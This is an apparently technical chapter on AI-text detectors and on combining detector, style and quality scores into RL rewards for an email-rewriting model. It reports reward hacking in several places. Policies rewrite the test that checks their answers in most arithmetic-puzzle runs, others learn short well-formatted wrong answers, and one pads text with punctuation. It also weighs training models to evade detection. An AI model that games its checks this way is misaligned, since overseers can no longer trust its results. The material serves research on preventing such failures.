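A style encoder compares an email with one person's writing, while an AI-text detector compares it with human and machine writing in general. The email model uses a detector to score naturalness, although how likely a text is to be machine-written differs from how natural it sounds.

### What the number means

Some detectors are classifiers trained on texts labeled as human-written or machine-written. Others need no labeled examples and use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. A common measure is perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words in the text. Machine text tends to have low perplexity, but so does plain or formulaic human prose.

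Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a result of "98% AI" may be a rescaled model score, a rank within a reference collection, or the share of sentences that look machine-written, rather than the probability that a machine wrote the text. Scores from different detectors also aren't comparable. When *Who Writes What* (2025) tested detectors on human texts from a public benchmark with a threshold of 0.5, one open detector flagged none of them and another flagged 99.3%.

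To calibrate a detector, developers choose a threshold that gives a known false-positive rate, the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags. *IdeaLens* (2026), which detects machine-generated ideas, set its threshold at the score that only 1% of 80,000 human documents exceeded. That rate may not hold for other kinds of writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark text and measured rates of 4.5% on English-only web pages and 28.5% on bilingual ones. Both figures are overestimates, because the method counts any machine text among its control pages as a false positive. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one public detector flagged 81.4% of human-written Kazakh passages and usually rated them as more machine-like than machine-written ones.

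Short texts are harder to classify because they contain less evidence. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) tested three detectors that need no labeled examples on texts of 10 to 200 tokens, and none of them caught 80% of machine texts at any of those lengths. It estimates that one of them, which uses word probabilities, would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%, while a 100-word email has about 130.

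The best current detectors do far better on long, unedited English. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest version of Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human documents and caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. With no errors in a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could still be about 0.03%. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker. The documents in the collection averaged 751 words. The researchers did not score Pangram on machine-polished human texts, because Pangram and the benchmarks define such editing differently.

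Detector results are hardest to interpret for lightly edited text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 80% of recent scientific abstracts after light AI editing and GPTZero flagged 49%. Whether those flags are errors depends on whether polishing counts as machine writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested essays from before ChatGPT and found very few false positives for the strict "AI" label. Including "mixed" labels and less confident results raised GPTZero's false-positive rate about tenfold.

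### Why a flag is not proof of authorship

Even when the error rates are known, they don't give the probability that a flagged text came from a machine. Schnell imagines 10,000 essays, 1% of them from AI, and a detector that catches 95% of machine essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. It flags 95 of the 100 machine essays and 495 of the 9,900 human essays, so

$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{95}{95 + 495} \approx 0.16$$

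If half the essays came from AI, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. When AI use is rare, the false-positive rate matters most. In the first population, with 100 machine essays and 9,900 human ones, a detector that catches 97% of machine essays and flags 0.01% of human ones would produce 97 correct flags and about one wrong one. If its false-positive rate for these writers were 1%, it would produce 99 wrong flags, and only about half of its flags would be correct.

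Some errors are unavoidable because people and machines can write the same text. Let $P_H(x)$ and $P_A(x)$ be the probabilities that a person and a machine would write text $x$. If both sources are equally common, the smallest average error that any detector can achieve is

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_x \min\{P_H(x),\, P_A(x)\}$$

A person or an AI could easily write "Thanks, Tuesday works for me", so the wording of such a reply can't show who wrote it. The low error rates that Desai and colleagues measured suggest that human and AI writing overlap little in long, unedited documents. But Schnell also notes that human writing has no single distribution, since a lawyer, a schoolchild and a scientist using a second language all write differently.

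False positives can affect some groups more than others. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the average false-positive rate was 61.3%. The rate fell to 11.6% after ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes this study, also reports that simplifying the vocabulary of American eighth-graders' essays made detectors flag more of them.

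Those figures apply to the detectors of 2023, but the problem persists. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2026 test in which sixteen systems flagged essays by English learners more often. The paper suggests that part of the gap may come from writing conditions, such as a formal register or a rigid template. The gap is avoidable in some settings. Schnell cites detectors built for one graduate admissions test that showed no disadvantage for non-native speakers.

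In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared 135,389 documents by non-native speakers with professionally edited versions of the same documents, which kept the author constant. On originals from 2018 to 2022, the false-positive rates of 13 public detectors ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. Editing lowered one detector's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so it shows that detectors are sensitive to style but doesn't measure a gap between native and non-native speakers. One of the researchers works for the editing company.

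Evidence on autistic writers is more limited. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, found that a detector flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general forums. They tested only one detector, released in 2019, and inferred whether writers were autistic from the forum they posted in.

These errors also matter when the detector supplies a reward. If it flags a person's own emails as AI-written, the naturalness score will penalize rewrites that match that person's style, while the style encoder rewards them. Running the detector on the person's earlier emails before training would reveal the problem.

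### The detector score as a reward

A designer might want to use a detector's score as a reward because natural writing is hard to reduce to rules. Experienced readers can recognize machine prose. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a study in which five people who used language models daily made only one error on 300 articles. A detector combines many cues into one number and can score thousands of rewrites per hour. *The Right Approach to Personalize LLM Style*, by Roman S, describes a small practitioner experiment that paired a detector with a style encoder.

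When a detector's score is used as a reward, every rewrite it scores comes from the policy. A perfect detector would therefore give every rewrite the same score, "machine", and the policy would learn nothing. Training relies on the detector rating some machine texts as more machine-like than others, and the designer has to hope that these differences reflect naturalness. Detectors also become less reliable on text optimized against them, and a score used as a reward is no longer an independent check on the rewrites.

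A policy learns faster from a graded score than from a yes-or-no reward. Suppose four rewrites receive naturalness scores of 0.05, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.35. With a pass mark of 0.5, all four fail and GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. With the graded scores, the advantages are about −1.17, −0.54, 0.18 and 1.52, so the policy can learn from the group even though no rewrite passed. Roman S also observed that yes-or-no rewards slowed learning.

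Naturalness in this sense is also separate from quality. Several of the detectors that Park and colleagues tested rated manuscripts as more machine-like after professional editing, which is meant to improve them. The email model therefore needs other evaluators to judge whether a rewrite is clear and correct.

### When quality and naturalness conflict

A reward model trained on human comparisons is the obvious evaluator for quality, but its score can conflict with the detector's. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) reasoned in *ReMoDetect* that language models trained to raise such scores might produce texts that score higher than human ones. When they tested a small public reward model without changing it, a random GPT-4 text outscored a random human text 92.8% of the time on short stories, and 79.0% of the time on average across stories, news and biomedical text.

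Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward model to separate human from machine text, which raised the average to 97.9%. They also suggested using the detector to train language models to write more varied, human-like text.

Adding a quality score to a detector score can cancel much of the signal. If one rewrite gets 0.9 for quality and 0.3 for naturalness, and another gets 0.6 for both, they have the same average and therefore the same advantage. ReMoDetect compared machine texts with human ones, so it doesn't show how often the two scores conflict among the machine texts that GRPO compares within a group. A trainer can check this by measuring the correlation between the scores on the policy's own outputs.

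Newer work finds a similar preference in language models that act as judges. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human judges found human and machine stories largely indistinguishable in quality. A language model judge strongly favored the machine stories and gave all of them perfect scores on several scales, including originality. Those scores could not have been used to train a policy, because identical rewards don't distinguish better stories from worse ones.

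The cause is uncertain. Earlier research found that judges overrate text that is predictable to them, so training that makes a model's writing more predictable might also make the model prefer predictable writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed models through successive stages of training and found that their stories became more predictable, but their preference for predictable stories barely changed. All the trained judges also failed a basic competence check when asked which story was more creative. One preferred a story's words in scrambled order to the story itself 87% of the time.

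Training on a judge's score can make the conflict worse. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write stories that a language model judge would prefer to human ones. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten.

### A discriminator that learns with the policy

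To counter this drift, Damani and colleagues, who work at MIT, trained a discriminator alongside the policy. It learns to distinguish example outputs, called demonstrations, from the policy's latest outputs, much as the 2019 style-transfer system kept retraining its classifier. The reward is

$$R(x,y) = c(x,y)\, D(\phi(y), x)$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the output passes a task check and 0 otherwise, $\phi$ extracts the features that the discriminator sees, and $D$ is its estimated probability that the output is a demonstration. For stories, passing means that a language model judge prefers the story to a human one. For a given prompt, let $p(z)$ be the share of demonstrations with features $z$ and $q(z)$ the share of the policy's outputs with them. The ideal discriminator then returns

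$$D_{\text{ideal}}(z) = \frac{p(z)}{p(z) + q(z)}$$

Suppose stories differ only in tone, and half of the policy's stories and a tenth of human stories are ominous. The ideal discriminator gives ominous stories a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and other stories 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64, so training makes ominous stories rarer. Once they make up a tenth of the policy's output, both kinds score 0.5 and training no longer favors either. Training against a fixed detector that gave ominous stories lower scores would keep making them rarer until none were left.

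The researchers tested the method on three tasks. In the third, the policy could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer.

| Task and measure | Before training | With the discriminator | With the task check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs: programs that pass all tests | 50% | 65% | Similar accuracy, but much larger rewrites |
| Writing stories: wins against human stories | 2% | 22% | Slightly more wins, but less human-like stories |
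| Arithmetic puzzles: problems actually solved | 20% | 60% | Cheating in over 96% of cases |

With the discriminator, the policy cheated on only 1% of the puzzles. The demonstrations for that task came from another language model, o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated too, so the result is about imitating mostly good examples rather than human likeness. A different language model from the one used in training judged the final stories, which makes the gain more credible, but no human readers evaluated them. When the discriminator's score was the whole reward, bug-fixing accuracy did not improve, which is further evidence that human-like output need not be correct.

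When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. The researchers therefore gave it another model's summaries of plot, style and tone instead. They also paused its training whenever its accuracy reached 80%, so that it didn't get too far ahead of the policy. This and other precautions reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it. Because the discriminator keeps changing, a score of 0.5 early in training doesn't mean the same as 0.5 later.

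For the email model, a discriminator could learn from one person's emails instead of human writing in general. But one person may have only a few hundred suitable emails, while the bug-fixing and story experiments used 22,000 and 25,000 training examples.

### The dispute over use

Training a language model on a detector's score can make its text harder to detect, even if the designer only wanted the text to sound natural. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how people use detectors.

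Detectors and suspicion of AI have harmed people who wrote their own work. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers reported being falsely accused of using AI for an assignment, with twice as many reports from Black teenagers as from white and Latino teenagers. They also describe an autistic professor who was falsely accused over emails. In May 2026, the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced a similar accusation, which did not stand. Desai and colleagues recount that many people mocked the magazine Granta, which had published the story, for asking the language model Claude whether AI had written it.

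Another argument for training on detector scores applies to texts that are only a means to an end. Roman S distinguishes marketing emails, where the text is a tool, from research papers and study reports, whose main value is the text itself. If a delivery notice reads more naturally, its recipient loses little by not knowing that a machine wrote it.

Other people need to know how a text was produced. Teachers want to see what a student can do, admissions offices want to assess the applicant, and publishers and readers may care whether a person wrote a story. A 2024 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite found that two-thirds of American teachers regularly used detectors. Desai and colleagues argue that in such settings a false accusation is far worse than missing a machine-written text, so a serious detector needs a false-positive rate close to zero.

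That standard would be harder to meet if machine text were harder to detect. As machine writing overlaps more with human writing, the lowest error a detector can achieve rises, so it must miss more machine texts or flag more human ones. Wrongly accused writers therefore have reason to oppose treating a detector's score as proof, but they don't benefit when other people's machine text becomes harder to recognize.

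The email model falls between these cases, because the same system could write a delivery notice or a personal apology. A designer who disclosed that AI wrote the emails could still aim for natural prose, though the disclosure might change how people receive the message. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2024 study in which an "AI" label influenced readers' ratings more than the text itself did.

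## Combining several scores into one reward

The style encoder, the detector and the content model each score every rewrite from the email model, but the update needs a single advantage, so an aggregation rule has to combine the three scores. A poor rule can ruin training even when every evaluator scores correctly.

### Four aggregation rules

Let $r_{k,i}$ be the score of component $k$ for text $i$ in a group. The simplest rule is a weighted sum of the $K$ components:

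$$r_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_{k,i}$$

The designer chooses the weights $w_k$. Liu and colleagues used 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for their story writer. Because the weighted scores are added, a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another.

A product allows much less of this:

$$r_i = \prod_{k=1}^{K} r_{k,i}^{\,w_k}$$

Suppose the reward is the product of the scores, each with a weight of 1. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 then give a reward of 0.09, while two scores of 0.5 give 0.25, although both pairs have the same sum. Any score of zero makes the reward zero.

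A gate credits component $k$ only if another component, $l$, reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde r_{k,i} = \begin{cases} r_{k,i} & \text{if } r_{l,i} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The gated score $\tilde r_{k,i}$ replaces $r_{k,i}$ in the reward. For example, a rewrite might get credit for style only if its similarity in meaning to the draft is at least 0.8. Damani and colleagues used a gate that counted the discriminator's score only for outputs that passed the task check.

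Ordinary GRPO adds the components first and standardizes the total. Separate normalization reverses this order. It standardizes each component within the group and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \bar r_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\bar r_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of component $k$ in the group. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) uses this rule and then standardizes the advantages again across the batch of prompts, which keeps the updates from growing as the designer adds components.

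### One group, different winners

Suppose the policy writes four texts that receive the following style and naturalness scores, with equal weights for both.

| Text | Style | Naturalness | Sum | Product | Normalized style | Normalized naturalness | Advantage from separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.75 | 0.760 | −1.34 | 1.06 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1.74 | 0.756 | −0.45 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
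| 3 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.088 | 0.45 | −0.94 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.046 | 1.34 | −1.06 | 0.28 |

The plain sum ranks the texts 1, 2, 3, 4, which is the detector's order and the reverse of the style encoder's. Naturalness scores span 0.90 in this group and style scores only 0.12, so naturalness determines the ranking even though the weights are equal. The product gives the same order.

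When each score is normalized separately, the texts rank 2, 4, 1, 3. Text 2 ranks first because it is almost as natural as text 1 and closer to the person's style. Dividing each score by its own standard deviation has the same effect as a weighted sum whose weights change with every group. In this group, a point of style counts 9.5 times as much as a point of naturalness.

Text 4 now ranks second although the detector gives it only 0.05. This is an improvement only if the small differences in style are real, because dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise too.

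Suppose text 2 moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday and so fails a gate on meaning. If the trainer normalizes first and then gives text 2 the group's lowest advantage, text 4 leads. If the trainer instead sets both of text 2's scores to zero before normalizing, the style scores span 0.92, and normalizing shrinks the style differences among the other three texts to almost nothing. Text 1 then leads with 2.12, compared with 0.16 for text 3 and 0.14 for text 4. The designer therefore has to choose whether to apply the gate before or after normalizing, as well as what threshold to use.

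### The case for separate normalization

*GDPO* argues that adding scores before normalizing them discards information. Suppose two texts are scored on two pass/fail tests and one text fails both. In a group of two, GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference between their total scores, so the better text gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both (with $G-1$ in the standard deviation). Normalizing each test's scores before adding them gives the better text 0.71 for passing one test and 1.41 for passing both.

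Separate normalization can also distinguish texts with the same total score. Suppose one of four texts passes only a meaning check, two pass only a length check, and the last fails both. GRPO treats the first three alike. With separate normalization, the text that passed the meaning check gets 0.73 and the two that passed the length check get 0.42 each, because a success that is rarer within the group has a larger standardized score. The rule therefore tends to favor the test that the policy passes less often.

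It doesn't do so in every group. The paper also considers three texts, where two pass only the first test and the third passes only the second, and reports that GDPO gives them non-zero advantages. Each text's two standardized scores are non-zero but exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero.

In the tool-calling experiment, GDPO reached 32.81% accuracy, 2.6 percentage points above GRPO, and produced the correct format 80.66% of the time, 4.3 points above GRPO. A second experiment trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME, a set of hard competition problems.

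| | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |

GRPO shortened the answers but reduced accuracy, while GDPO shortened them further with almost no loss of accuracy. The paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms" GRPO is too strong. A 7-billion-parameter model was slightly more accurate with GRPO on two of five benchmarks. In a programming task with three rewards, models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO led to fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

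In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) compared normalizing rewards before adding them with normalizing their sum. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. One reward was the share of sampled answers that agreed with a given answer, which runs from 0 to 1. The other was the model's certainty about its own tokens, which has a different scale. They changed only how they computed the advantage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 73.0% when they normalized each reward separately and 69.4% when they added the rewards first. When they added first, the certainty reward dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten.

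Each of these figures comes from a single run. Separate normalization alone also did not keep training stable. Without an extra penalty on a small share of tokens, accuracy fell from 56.6% at step 240 to 1.1% at step 260. Aggregation is probably not the only cause, because neither reward measured whether an answer was right.

### How a sum can reward failure

Training can also fail when all the component scores are correct. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2, because the policy had learned to write short, well-formatted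 wrong answers.

The answer checker marked these answers as wrong, but this information was lost when its score was added to the format and length scores. A wrong answer that follows the format and length rules earns 2 points, while a correct answer that breaks both rules earns 1. A wrong answer that follows only the format rule also earns 1, so GRPO treats it the same as the correct answer. Yuan and colleagues call this profile aliasing.

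The policy then has trouble recovering. If it has a 9% chance of solving each problem, a group of eight answers has a 47% chance of containing no correct one. Accuracy doesn't vary in such a group, so only format and length affect the advantages. Average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 55.92% before training to 37.53% by the end.

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training. For each component, it tracks a running mean $\mu_k$, a running standard deviation $\sigma_k$ and the latest change in the mean, $\Delta_k$. With the default settings, and without a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the weights are

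$$u_k = \mathrm{softplus}\big(5(\bar\mu - \mu_k)\big)\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}\right)\mathrm{softplus}(-5\Delta_k), \qquad w_k = \frac{K\,u_k}{\sum_j u_j}$$

Here $\bar\mu$ is the average of the components' means, and $\mathrm{softplus}(z) = \log(1+e^z)$, which is close to zero for very negative $z$ and close to $z$ for large positive $z$. A component gains weight if its mean is below the others', if its scores vary a lot relative to their mean, or if it has stopped improving.

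Suppose accuracy averages 0.09, and format and length average 0.94 each. If the weights depend only on how far each average falls short of 1, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.6 and the other two get about 0.2 each. A wrong answer with full marks for format and length then earns about 0.4, while a correct answer with zero for both earns about 2.6. Under equal weights, the wrong answer would earn more.

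Yuan and colleagues also tried fixed weights that favor accuracy, and combined both weighting schemes with GDPO. The table gives average scores out of 100 on the three benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 |
| GRPO, fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 |
| GRPO, AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 |
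| GDPO, equal weights | 52.54 | 86.20 | 85.83 |
| GDPO, AMRP | 57.24 | 66.38 | 65.79 |

Compared with equal weights, AMRP scored 23 points higher on accuracy, but 24 points lower on format and 25 lower on length. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the longer reasoning that hard problems need, which makes more answers hit the generation limit before closing the required tags. AMRP is still the better choice here because a mathematics answer has to be right, even though equal weights gave a higher average across the three scores (75.35 to 66.75). On a 7-billion-parameter model, AMRP raised accuracy from 15.87 to 18.60 and lowered each of the other scores by less than one point.

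By default, however, AMRP gives more weight to the component that lags, whether or not it matters most. In these experiments, the lagging component was also the important one. In the email model, the lagging score might come from a detector that recognizes almost everything the policy writes. AMRP would then keep moving weight to the detector's score, even if the rewrites were losing their meaning.

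Adaptive weights also have less to correct when the components rise together. For open-ended questions, Yuan and colleagues used ArmoRM's ratings of helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which are highly correlated. AMRP raised the average test score only from 78.92 to 79.50, and ArmoRM supplied those scores as well as the reward.

### Why the easier score wins

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove that under certain conditions training always drifts towards the easier score. Their theorem concerns a single prompt and two pass/fail scores, a primary one such as correctness and an auxiliary one such as brevity. The policy has three possible actions:

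- The null action earns neither score.
- The auxiliary action always earns the auxiliary score. With probability $\eta$, it earns the primary score too.
- The primary action earns both scores with the same probability $\eta$. Otherwise it earns the primary score alone with probability $\rho$, and nothing if that attempt fails.

The aggregation rule must be symmetric, so that swapping the two scores leaves the reward unchanged. Passing one test must earn more than passing none, and passing both must earn at least as much as passing one. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, GRPO's average updates drive the probability of the auxiliary action towards 1 from any starting policy, even one that strongly prefers the primary action.

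For example, let $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, and let the reward be the plain sum. The auxiliary action earns $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.10$ on average. The primary action earns $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 1 = 1.01$. For a symmetric rule $f$, the gap is always

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big]$$

The primary action loses because it sometimes fails, and the rule pays no more for the harder success than for the easier one.

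This outcome counts as reward hacking only if the designer values the primary score more. Someone who cares equally about brevity and correctness should prefer the auxiliary action, since it earns more in total. The auxiliary action can also take over slowly. Li and colleagues calculated the exact average updates for this example, starting from a policy that chose the primary action 45% of the time and the auxiliary action 5% of the time. The primary action became more common at first, and the auxiliary action took 10,235 updates to reach 99%. The proof assumes average updates without sampling noise, and it doesn't cover unequal weights or separate normalization.

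### Putting one score first

To break the symmetry, Li and colleagues propose Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), which credits auxiliary scores only if a chosen anchor score is satisfied:

$$r_i = r_{\text{anchor},i}\; \frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k\, r_{k,i}}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

The sums run over the auxiliary components, and each $\lambda_k$ sets the size of a bonus. With correctness as the anchor, brevity as the only auxiliary score and $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0 regardless of length, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a correct short one earns 1. In the same three-action model, the primary action now wins from any starting policy, provided it has a nonzero chance of success.

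TAG can also choose the anchor automatically. It trains a separate copy of the model on each score for 300 steps and picks the score that moved its copy least, measured by KL divergence per token. The reasoning is that an easily exploited score quickly pulls the policy towards texts that the starting model almost never wrote. This test picked correctness in every experiment, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true objective. In the email case, a content score might cause little drift only because leaving the draft unchanged satisfies it, whereas the policy has to change the writing to improve a style score.

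The main experiments included training a 4-billion-parameter model with one reward for a correct mathematics answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. Pass@4 is the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Aggregation | pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 |
| Sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 |
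| Smaller of the two scores | 0.219 | 9 |
| Separate normalization (MO-GRPO) | 0.217 | 9 |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 |

With TAG, the policy solved 58.1% of problems, compared with 22.0% with the equal sum. Its accuracy was about five points lower than with training on correctness alone, and its answers were 44% shorter. Under the other four rules that used both scores, the policy stopped reasoning and wrote only a guess of about nine tokens.

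Taking the smaller score failed even though it never rewards a short wrong answer. For pass/fail scores, it is the same as multiplying them. Both rules give full credit to a lucky guess and none to a correct solution of 300 tokens, so the policy learns to guess. TAG avoids this by giving a correct long solution half the reward. Multiplying strict pass/fail checks for style and meaning would cause the same problem in email rewriting, because a faithful rewrite in the wrong style would earn nothing.

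### Do lower weights and normalization prevent collapse?

Li and colleagues hold that neither lowering the auxiliary weight nor normalizing the scores reliably prevents collapse. However, *GDPO* reports gains from normalizing, and Yuan and colleagues report gains from reweighting.

Lowering a score's weight doesn't always reduce its influence in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation scales up even small differences. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and one is short, the short answer gets the same advantage with a brevity weight of 0.1 as with a weight of 1. The lower weight therefore has no effect on the problems where the policy most needs to learn correctness.

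Li and colleagues tested this with a deliberately faulty auxiliary reward for negative answers, which are right for only about 5% of the problems. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the policy gave negative answers almost every time at every auxiliary weight they tried, from 0.1 to 0.5. On a 4-billion-parameter model, a weight of 0.1 was low enough to avoid collapse, with a pass@4 of 0.616. A weight that is safe for one model may therefore fail for another.

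*GDPO* largely agrees about fixed weights. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers. A gate that gave the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO and this gate, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The gate works the same way as TAG, so the two papers disagree more about normalization than about gates.

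Li and colleagues' main experiments tested MO-GRPO, which standardizes each component separately but lacks GDPO's second step across the batch. Their theorem doesn't apply to MO-GRPO, because separate normalization gives a rare primary success a larger advantage than a common auxiliary one. In their calculations for $\rho = 0.9$, training with MO-GRPO ended at the auxiliary action when $\eta$ was 0.1 but stayed with the primary action when $\eta$ was 0.2. The outcome therefore depends on the task, specifically on how often a single output can satisfy both scores.

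Li and colleagues rewarded answers under 200 tokens, while a policy trained only on correctness needed 310 on average. The limit in *GDPO* was 4,000 tokens, which leaves much more room for reasoning. This could explain why normalization worked in *GDPO* but failed for Li and colleagues, although the models and training data also differed. Yuan and colleagues found a result in between. Replacing GRPO with GDPO at equal weights raised accuracy from 37.53 to 52.54, so normalization prevented most of the damage, but the untrained model still did better.

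AMRP isn't a fixed weight, so the weight tests don't refute it. But the same arithmetic limits what it can do under GRPO. When every answer in a group is wrong, the accuracy scores are all equal, so the large weight on accuracy has no effect, and standardization scales the small weights on format and length back up to full size. AMRP can favor correct answers only in groups that contain at least one. Its results suggest that such groups were common enough in training, but not that they would be on harder problems.

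None of the three papers compares TAG with GDPO or AMRP in its main experiments. The evidence for gates is strongest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the primary score almost perfectly. Someone designing a reward for email rewriting would have to gate on a content model's similarity score. If that score wrongly fell below the threshold for a good rewrite, the rewrite would also lose its credit for style and naturalness, so the designer would need to test the threshold on real drafts.

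### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, avoid a combined reward altogether. They argue that conflicting scores compete within each update and produce a compromise that serves none of them well. Their method, PRISM, trains one positive policy for each reward and one negative policy that learns to produce texts with a low score on any reward. When the system writes, it combines their probabilities for each next token $v$:

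$$\pi(v) \propto \frac{\prod_k \pi_k^{+}(v)^{\alpha_k}}{\pi^{-}(v)^{\gamma}}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

Suppose an email can open with "Hi" or "Dear". The style policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the naturalness policy 0.5 each, and the negative policy 0.3 and 0.7. With $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = \gamma = 1$, "Hi" gets $0.6 \times 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.00$ and "Dear" gets $0.4 \times 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.29$. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 0.78 and 0.22. A user who wants a closer imitation could raise the weight on the style policy without further training.

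The policies share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix, so PRISM doesn't need a full copy of the model for each reward. But it still has to compute every token once per policy. The three evaluators in the email case would require four computations per token, both in training and in use.

Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with GDPO and with GRPO on either the sum or the product of the rewards. They used two sets of science questions, with rewards for accuracy and format. The overall score averages format, accuracy and the share of answers that were right on both. On a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, PRISM scored 62.73 and the next best method, GDPO, scored 44.96. Much of this gap came from format. On a 3-billion-parameter model, PRISM led the best alternative, GRPO on the sum, by only 0.6 points.

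For a third model, the paper reports a lead of 8.0 points, but one of the averages used to calculate it doesn't match its components. If that average is computed the same way as those in the other rows, the lead is about 2.6 points. PRISM therefore came first on all three models, but by a wide margin on only one.

### Repairing a style reward with extra terms

Designers often respond to each failure by adding another component to the reward. In *Fighting Style Collapse*, Roman S describes a case close to the email example, training a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite emails, text messages and chat messages in the style of a single short story about a cat that plays the piano. The experiment was small and has not been replicated.

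The main reward came from StyleDistance. The system matched each generated sentence to the most similar sentence in the reference text and summed the similarities, so every additional sentence could raise the reward. Training also had no KL penalty. In preliminary runs, the policy raised its style score by inserting many commas and other punctuation marks.

Roman S therefore added three terms to the style reward with equal weight:

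- A length penalty that grows once a text exceeds a limit.
- A similar penalty for too many punctuation marks.
- A reward for keeping the named entities of the original, such as people and companies.

The last term was the only one that protected meaning. The author found it sufficient, but it can't detect every change that matters in an email, such as changing "Anna can join us" to "Anna can't join us", because the name stays the same.

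Another risk was that the policy would write every sentence in whichever of the reference text's styles was easiest to imitate. To prevent this, Roman S randomly withheld credit for matching particular reference sentences, much as rubric dropout leaves out random items from a list of scoring criteria. Sentences that resembled the rest of the reference text lost credit more often. If $D_i$ is the sum of sentence $i$'s similarities to all the others and $D_{\max}$ is the largest such sum, the probability of withholding credit is

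$$p_i = \min\left(0.9,\ \left(\frac{D_i}{D_{\max}}\right)^{10}\right)$$

A sentence with 95% of the largest sum loses its credit 60% of the time, and one with 80% loses it 11% of the time. If this would remove all the style credit from a text, the system removes none of it for that step.

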